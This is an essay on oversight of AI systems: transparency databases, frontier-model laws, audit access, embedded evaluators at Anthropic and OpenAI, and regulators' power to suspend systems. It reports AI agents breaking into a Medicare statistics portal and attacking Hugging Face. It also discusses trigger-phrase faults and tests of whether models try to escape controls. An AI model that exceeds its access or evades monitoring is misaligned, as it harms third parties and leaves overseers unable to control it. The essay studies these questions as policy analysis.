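The EU already has a central register for a different kind of decision. Under its Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes or restricts a user's content must tell the user why. It must also send this *statement of reasons* to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, which anyone can search and download almost in real time.

*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) analysed 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, about 41 every second. The database now holds billions. Shopping sites dominate the total. Google Shopping alone can add hundreds of millions of removed product listings in a month, according to *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, an independent site that summarises the data. A chart of all the statements would therefore mostly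 show what happens to product listings.

Trujillo and colleagues compared the statements with the same platforms' transparency reports. They found that a remarkable fraction of the data was inconsistent, with X (formerly Twitter) the worst case. The database's categories also didn't always suit what the platforms had to report, so its design caused some of the problems. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) studied 1.58 billion statements from the months around the 2024 European elections and found that many of the problems persisted. Platforms' moderation showed no significant change around the elections, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the platforms had done nothing special or the database hadn't recorded what they did.

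The European Commission has since given transparency reports a common format whose categories match the database's, so that anyone can compare the two at scale. In a case study of Instagram, *From Reports to Reality* (2025) also compares them with the platform's risk assessment and independent audit reports. If a platform reports 100,000 suspended accounts but the database contains 60,000, a regulator can ask it to explain the missing 40,000. Matching figures prove little, because the platform supplied both. The database also leaves out the posts themselves, so a researcher can't judge whether a platform was right to remove them.

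The database's effect on enforcement is much less clear. The Commission says that it helps with monitoring, but the first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for other failings: misleading "verified" badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. The last two limited outsiders' ability to check the platform. The EU has therefore shown that it will punish a company for obstructing scrutiny, which New York City has hardly done, but the fine isn't evidence that the billions of statements in the database have changed how platforms moderate.

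### What frontier developers must publish

State laws in the US place similar duties on developers of the most capable AI models, often called *frontier* models. Most of the duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027, according to GLACIS, a compliance firm. The legislature amended it to follow California's law closely.

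| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| What developers publish | A framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same |
| Serious safety incidents | Report to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report to the state within 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
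| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California also requires developers to summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally, forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and protects employees who report dangers. Employees can often check a report that outsiders can't, so protecting them may improve its accuracy more than requiring further disclosures would.

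Neither law requires an independent audit. A developer covered by SB 53 must state the extent to which outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but it can comply by stating that none did. It may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from published documents if it describes the redactions and keeps the full version for five years. A $1 million penalty is only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest companies.

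Developers also disclose less than they might. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave companies an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The 2025 edition included new companies and new questions, so the lower average doesn't mean that every developer became more secretive. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release. The largest developers scored near the middle, and the index's researchers suggest that they want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little to gain from a high one. The index measures disclosure rather than safety, so a developer could score well by candidly describing a dangerous model.

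### What an audit needs beyond a report

An audit can provide the check that a published report lacks, if the auditor has the means to carry it out. The auditor needs records of what the system did, access to the system and the people who built it, a standard to judge it against, independence from the organisation, and freedom to publish. The organisation must also have a duty to respond. New York City's law meets only some of these requirements.

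| Need | What New York City's law provides |
|---|---|
| Records | Past selection figures, which several employers may pool if they use the same tool |
| Access | Usually none to the vendor's model or training data |
| Standard | A formula for the impact ratio, but no pass mark |
| Independence | The auditor can have no financial stake, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor |
| Freedom to publish | The employer decides whether the report appears |
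| Duty to respond | None, even if the ratio is very low |

The clearest evidence of what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from outside AI. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants usually picked and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit when the true readings were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. An AI audit is harder to recheck than a pollution reading, but a regulator or industry body could assign and pay AI auditors in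 the same way.

A duty to respond is easy to add. The organisation could have 30 days either to accept each finding and name the person who will fix it, or to reject it in writing with reasons. Without such a duty, even an excellent audit's findings can go without a formal resolution, as did the vulnerabilities that TSA inspectors submitted.

### Why testing outputs leaves questions open

Auditors can often only send a system questions and study its answers, as any customer could. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is not enough, and they describe two further kinds of access.

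| Access | What the auditor can use | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Evidence of how the system behaves on the cases tried |
| White-box | The model's internal values, and the ability to retrain it | Stronger searches for failures, and signs of abilities that the model doesn't normally show |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | The likely cause of a fault, and knowledge of what the developer already knew |

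Output tests can reveal faults, but passing them is weak evidence that a model has none. A random sample with no errors puts an upper limit on the likely error rate, but only for the kind of questions sampled. Suppose the model misbehaves only when a request contains a particular phrase. If none of the auditor's questions contains that phrase, repeating the test won't reveal the fault. An auditor with white-box access can search much more efficiently for inputs that make the model misbehave. They can also retrain a copy of the model slightly to see whether it lacks the ability to fulfil dangerous requests or has merely learned to refuse them.

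Testing the finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Apollo's example is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack arose much earlier in development than outside testing usually takes place. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and testers can't learn this from the model's answers. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from wider access, but its argument is sound.

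The main objection to giving auditors deeper access is that it could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work on the company's premises, or through an interface that lets them run tests without copying the model. Two leading developers began trying versions of these arrangements in the autumn of 2026.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

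In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving employee-like access to a team of six from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. In a Ukrainian report on the agreement, Sizov (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it can't veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

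These terms are better than METR's earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's account of one risk, but the company could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic didn't redact anything, but readers had to trust that it would also have allowed a harsher review to appear.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access" in September, but the agreements the company announced with four organisations in November are more limited. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. If an OpenAI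 employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether OpenAI would detect it | OpenAI's internal tests of model behaviour |
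| Access | Close to that of internal risk staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set beforehand | Confidential information, but not merely unfavourable findings | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| Length | Anthropic promised ongoing access | Four months | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment planned for 2027 |

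The other two assessors at OpenAI have different jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest training run of one type and expects to test its monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work, though potentially useful.

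**Scope.** Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out to answer the narrow but important question of whether models tried to escape control during internal use. Outsiders could not discover this from a released product. But the result depends on what Apollo gets to see. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a conclusion.

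**Redaction.** The most informative test so far is METR's first assessment under closer access, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, although it had announced much narrower categories three weeks earlier. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and list what was missing, so readers know how much they have to take on trust, but they can't check METR's reasoning.

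Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Transluce can't publish anything about internal-only models, but its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee may be able to act on them, but the public won't know whether it should have acted.

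OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for disclosure periods and lets the company ask assessors to delay publication. A short delay is reasonable if a report describes a security hole that engineers need to close. But suppose an assessment takes four months, publication waits another two and the company releases a new model every three months. By the time the public reads about a fault, two more models may have it. An agreement should therefore set a maximum delay and require the company to fix urgent faults without waiting for the report.

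Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can keep either company's arrangement going. Apollo's and Transluce's pilots end on schedule unless OpenAI agrees to continue, and OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets any further access it requests. Transluce will at least publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners have legal powers and banks can't tell them to leave.

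### For and against voluntary access

The best argument for voluntary access is that the public has already learned something from it that a company's own report left out. In August, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR read both versions and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it was more reassuring than the evidence.

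Anthropic had set itself a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. No US state law gives an outsider the access needed to reach this judgement. According to NPR, METR's findings prompted calls for new legislation, so they reached people who might eventually impose consequences.

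A month before METR's team started work, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that it has no authority Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

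Gyges is right that METR's authority is limited. METR can disagree with Anthropic in public, but it can't make the company pause a training run or respond to a finding. Gyges's worry about METR's independence is also reasonable, although METR was willing to suggest that Anthropic had crossed a warning threshold, which is some evidence of independence. But Gyges goes too far in treating the arrangement as worthless, because the alternative in late 2026 was to rely on Anthropic's public report alone.

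A company can also withhold voluntary access when it matters. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute, with which it had worked before, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. That was a month before Anthropic announced METR's closer access. A company that can choose its evaluators for each model can replace a demanding one with a friendlier one, though that may not have been the reason here.

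Voluntary access may also make lawmakers think that binding rules are unnecessary, much as Green fears that the promise of human oversight helps bad systems win approval. The calls for legislation after METR's report suggest that voluntary access can have the opposite effect, at least when evaluators are free to publish unwelcome findings. Evaluators should therefore be least willing to give up the freedom to publish. They should also ask for an agreement of fixed length, a deadline for the company to answer each finding, and the right to announce publicly if the company ends the agreement early. These conditions would make it embarrassing for a company to dismiss its evaluators, but it could still refuse to renew the agreement.

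## Setting up outside bodies that can order a change or a stop

METR can tell the public that Anthropic may have crossed a warning threshold, but only Anthropic can decide to pause. Even an honest company has a reason to carry on, because it keeps the profits while other people suffer part of the harm.

Suppose a system is worth £1 million a day, all of it profit to the company that runs it. An accident would do £100 million of damage, and the company would have to pay for 30% of that. If all the damage is counted, the system should stop once the daily chance of an accident exceeds 1%. But the company doesn't lose money on average by continuing until the chance exceeds 3.3% (£1 million ÷ £30 million). Between those two figures, the company profits from a risk that isn't worth taking. Making it pay for more of the damage would narrow the gap, but a company can't pay out more than it has, and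 people who never learn what harmed them can't sue.

An outside body can close the gap if the law gives it the right powers. Each of the six main powers is weak without some of the others.

| Power | What the body can do | Why it isn't enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| License | Forbid anyone to run a system without a permit, and attach conditions | The system may change after approval |
| Inspect | Visit, run tests and question staff | Inspectors who find a fault can't make anyone fix it |
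| Demand data | Obtain logs, test results and incident reports | The company may leave out the worst part |
| Order changes | Require a repair by a set date | The system may do harm in the meantime |
| Suspend | Halt all or part of a system's use | The body has to know that something is wrong |
| Fine | Punish a breach | The fine comes after the harm, and a rich company can afford it |

### How California stopped Cruise

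California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has several of these powers over driverless cars. A company needs one DMV permit to test the cars on public roads without a driver and another to offer them to the public.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too and stopped. It then started to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

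Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the company showed a video that ended at the first stop, and didn't mention the dragging. The DMV heard about the rest from another agency and obtained the full video ten days later. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had meant to play the full version, but that connection problems had probably kept some regulators from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud, although at least 100 employees already knew about it.

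On 24 October the DMV suspended both of Cruise's permits. It considered the cars unsafe and said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Because Cruise couldn't operate without the permits, the DMV didn't have to persuade the company or win a lawsuit first. Cruise then halted its driverless cars across the country, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. Losing the permits affected Cruise far more than the fines did. Those fines, from a state commission, the federal road safety agency and federal prosecutors, came to about $2.1 million, which was trivial for a business that had cost General Motors more than $10 billion.

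However, the DMV depended on a second source. If no other agency had seen the full video, the DMV might have judged the crash based on Cruise's account.

### The freeway order against Waymo

Three years later the DMV issued a narrower order. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 on 5 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes another incident, in which a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. A driver's video of it spread on social media. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state.

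ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that no injuries or collisions had resulted. The DMV acted because the problem kept recurring. According to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), Waymo's cars had made similar incursions on 18 May, and the November ones happened despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed. Waymo had paused its freeway rides in May and resumed them in late July after saying that it had updated its software. This time, the ban stays until Waymo gives the DMV evidence that satisfies it that the cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. The permit therefore puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows the most about the fault.

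The best argument against such orders is that they can lead to deaths. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, reported by Fortune in November 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The company provides over half a million rides a week. If each ride covers 5 miles and human drivers have three injury crashes per million miles (both figures are invented), human drivers would have about 7.5 injury crashes a week over the same distance, and Waymo would have 1.35. Stopping the whole service for ten weeks could cause about 60 more injury crashes if every rider switched to a car with a human driver.

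This is a strong argument against suspending the whole service, but a much weaker one against the DMV's order, which left Waymo's taxis running on city streets and may only make riders' trips longer. Waymo began offering the public freeway rides only in November 2025, so most of its record comes from other roads. A good average also doesn't show that the cars are safe around people repairing a freeway, who are a tiny share of the people the cars pass.

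### What a duty to report would have added in Australia

Police, road workers and other drivers can see a car misbehave, but an AI agent can do damage that nobody outside the company notices. This happened in Australia in June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that the government tabled in parliament. An internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that wasn't public. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models.

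OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message a day and a half later.

| Delay | Days | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 | Monitoring agents while they run |
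| From that record to the email | At least 29 | A legal deadline for reporting |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 | A staffed office that receives such reports |

With a 72-hour deadline, the email would have arrived about 26 days earlier. That would have mattered, because the portal's security hole was still there when Services Australia checked in mid-September, and an attacker could have found it too. But most of the delay came before OpenAI had noticed anything. A duty that starts only when a company discovers an incident may give it a reason not to look for one. The law should therefore also require developers to monitor their agents, and the deadline should run from when a reasonably careful developer would have discovered the breach.

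OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* nevertheless calls the timing and method of disclosure "inadequate" and recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. The reports would cover cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, in which a system acts against its developer's intentions.

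The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). It plans a regulator that could penalise developers for reporting late or refusing independent tests. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) adds that the review also suggested making it a criminal offence to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. These plans give developers a reason to be careful and would get information to the government sooner. The regulator would also need a power like the DMV's to suspend an agent's use, so that it could act on a report while the agent is still attacking other websites. It should also be able to compare a developer's report with the original logs, because the report may be incomplete, as Cruise's account of its crash was.

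### Inspectors who work on site

A regulator with its own staff inside a company doesn't have to wait for a report. US nuclear and banking regulators have worked this way for decades.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. They watch the control room, check equipment and sit in on meetings. The plant must give them the same access that regular employees have, and staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. An inspector who finds a serious hazard reports it to the NRC, which can order an immediate shutdown. It did so in 1987 at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, after receiving reports that control-room operators were sleeping on duty.

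The NRC has also held back from ordering a shutdown. In 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year to check for cracks, but the agency let the plant run until mid-February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The agency's inspector general concluded that it had allowed the delay largely to limit the company's costs. An outside body can take on the same bias towards continued operation that it is meant to correct.

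Bank examiners work inside the largest banks, where they can read internal records and question managers. They can require a bank to fix a problem, and their agencies can restrict its business. In 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until it improved its management, and kept the limit for seven years. But Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in 2023. The Federal Reserve's review found that supervisors had seen many of the problems but hadn't made the bank fix them fast enough. An earlier report for the New York Federal Reserve described examiners who deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up.

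| | Nuclear inspectors | Bank examiners | What an AI regulator could copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they see | The plant, its records and its staff at work | Internal records, models and managers | Access equal to an employee's, as a legal right and without notice |
| What follows from a finding | The NRC can order repairs or a shutdown | Their agency can order repairs or limit the bank's business | A deadline for each repair, after which a limit applies automatically |
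| Protection against capture | Inspectors normally move on after seven years at most | The lead examiner changes regularly | Short postings, and a ban on joining the company soon afterwards |
| How it has failed | Senior officials put off a shutdown | Findings piled up without consequences | Published reasons whenever officials overrule an inspector |

The assessors embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI have some of this access but no authority to order a change or a stop. Giving similar teams legal powers would be a good way to oversee the leading developers, because these companies are few and their riskiest work may happen long before they release a model.

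Nuclear licences also specify which safety equipment must be working. If a fault lasts longer than a set number of hours, the operator has to shut the reactor down without waiting for an inspector to decide. A licence for an AI developer could similarly require it to pause its internal agents whenever their monitoring has been off for an hour.

Other features transfer less well to AI. Developers can copy a model to many data centres and replace it within months, whereas a reactor stays in one place and changes slowly. They also have far fewer agreed safety standards than reactor engineers do. No government could post inspectors at every bank and benefits office that uses AI, so licences for the riskiest uses and surprise inspections are more realistic there.

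### Control by citizens and affected people

Regulators usually ask whether a system is safe and lawful, and less often whether the public wants it at all. In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, a 2024 political theory paper, Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that citizens should decide the second question, which can't be settled by holding individual officials or developers to account. Accountability comes too late for people a system has already harmed, and it misses harms that no single decision caused. When Kentucky withdrew an error-prone system for detecting benefit fraud, for instance, social workers didn't regain the skills and discretion they had lost to automation.

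Bogiatzis-Gibbons sets out two levels of democratic control. The *weak* form covers only the government's own use of AI. It requires that citizens know which systems exist and what they are for, that a specific law authorise each significant use, and that a body independent of the executive enforce that law. The model for this body is Sun Yat-sen's proposal for a separate branch of government to supervise officials, which Taiwan partly adopted as its Control Yuan. The body could halt an AI system, restrict it or order changes to its development. If creating a new branch would require too much constitutional reform, the legislature could instead appoint the board of an agency and allow the board to be removed only for good cause.

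The *strong* form extends to private companies. A citizens' assembly would decide the broad purposes for which anyone may use AI, and sector bodies would set binding rules for their fields. The body for elderly care, for example, would have seats for residents, care workers and managers. Members would judge the values at stake, with help from experts who disagree with one another, but wouldn't choose training data or accuracy measures.

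Amsterdam's Participation Council called for an end to the city's welfare algorithm in March 2022, but it could only advise, and the city ran a live pilot in 2023. With a veto, the Council could have spared the city the cost of that pilot. A real drawback is that a veto might also have blocked a system that turned out to be fairer than the caseworkers. A harder problem is deciding who counts as affected. Bogiatzis-Gibbons accepts that the answer will shift and that excluded groups need a way to challenge it. The weak form mostly avoids this problem because existing voters and legislatures do the choosing, and it covers the systems that are hardest for people to avoid.

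**Appeals** give affected people some power without any new assembly, but few people use them. If 5% of the benefits office's 1,000 wrongly cut-off claimants appeal and 80% of them win, only 40 get their money back that way. The office can also lose those 40 cases and leave the fault in place, as Australia's Robodebt scheme kept averaging incomes while tribunals cancelled individual debts. An appeals body should therefore be able to act on patterns. For example, five successful appeals on the same ground in a month could require the office to suspend that kind of cut-off and recheck the earlier ones.

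**Collective action** can force a change or a stop when no such rule exists. In November 2019, with a test case before the Federal Court and a class action under way, the Australian government stopped raising debts from income averaging alone under its Robodebt scheme. By then the scheme had run for more than four years. Lawsuits are slow, and people can join one only if they know that a system treated them all the same way. Unions, tenants' groups and legal charities can find this out by comparing cases, so they should have the right to complain to the regulator on behalf of people who don't know they have grounds for a complaint.

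### Whether regulators have the staff

All of this requires people who understand the systems. In February 2026, the UK's equality, communications and data protection regulators told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights what they lack. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces discrimination law, has had a budget of £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said amounted to a 35% cut over ten years. Ofcom, the communications regulator, was much better off, with about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, but still named the pace of change as its biggest challenge. None of the three can refuse approval to a new AI product. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) adds that the shortages make much enforcement reactive.

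These are good reasons not to give a regulator powers without money, but weaker reasons against regulation, because the most dangerous systems come from a handful of companies. Ten inspectors at each of five developers, at £150,000 a person, would cost £7.5 million a year. That is nearly half of the EHRC's budget but very little for the developers, who could pay for it through a compulsory fee. US nuclear plants and national banks already fund their regulators this way. The law should set the fee, so that a company can't bargain over it with its own inspector. Recruitment will be harder than funding, since developers can pay far more for the same skills. The Australian Computer Society asked "Where are those people?" in response to its government's plan.

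Some members of the committee favoured a single AI regulator, which Baroness Chakrabarti compared to the one for medicines. The regulators preferred a coordinating body, arguing that AI has too many uses for one agency to know them all. Both sides are partly right. A hospital regulator is better placed to judge a tool that reads scans, but it can't supervise the training of a general-purpose model that hospitals, banks and armies will all use, so that work needs a specialist body.

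### Speed, caution and the power of the state

Outside bodies are slow. British police first used live facial recognition in 2016, and Stephenson said that the government was only now looking into regulating it. Even the DMV's order against Waymo came six days after the incident on Highway 101, and a software agent can do damage in seconds. An outside body therefore can't replace the person monitoring the system or the automatic limit, but it can make sure that both are in place before the system runs. If the law lets its orders take effect immediately, with a hearing afterwards, it can also act quickly on recurring faults.

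A regulator may also be too cautious. The public will blame it for an accident it could have prevented, but rarely for the accidents that a banned system would have avoided. Narrow orders reduce the harm from excess caution, as the freeway ban did. The regulator should also publish an estimate of the harm a stop might cause, and have a deadline for judging the company's evidence that it has fixed the problem. If the regulator misses the deadline, a court should decide whether the order stays, because lifting it automatically would reward a company for overwhelming the regulator with paperwork.

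The most serious objection is that a government able to stop any AI system gains a great deal of power. A single US order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone in June 2026. A government could use this power to favour companies that support it, or to suspend a model whose answers it dislikes. Governments also run some of the most harmful systems, as the Dutch benefits scandal showed, so a regulator that answers to ministers would have to police the government it works for.

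Bogiatzis-Gibbons proposes separating the regulator from the executive, though this is difficult in the United States, where Supreme Court rulings limit Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal by the president. The regulator's independence also depends on who appoints its members. Sun wanted voters to elect the supervisory branch, but in Taiwan the president nominates its members. Other safeguards don't rely on the regulator's independence. The law can list the only grounds for a stop, require published reasons for each order, and give the company and the system's users a quick appeal to a court. Under such a law, a minister who wanted to suspend a chatbot for criticising the government would have to show a judge what danger it posed.
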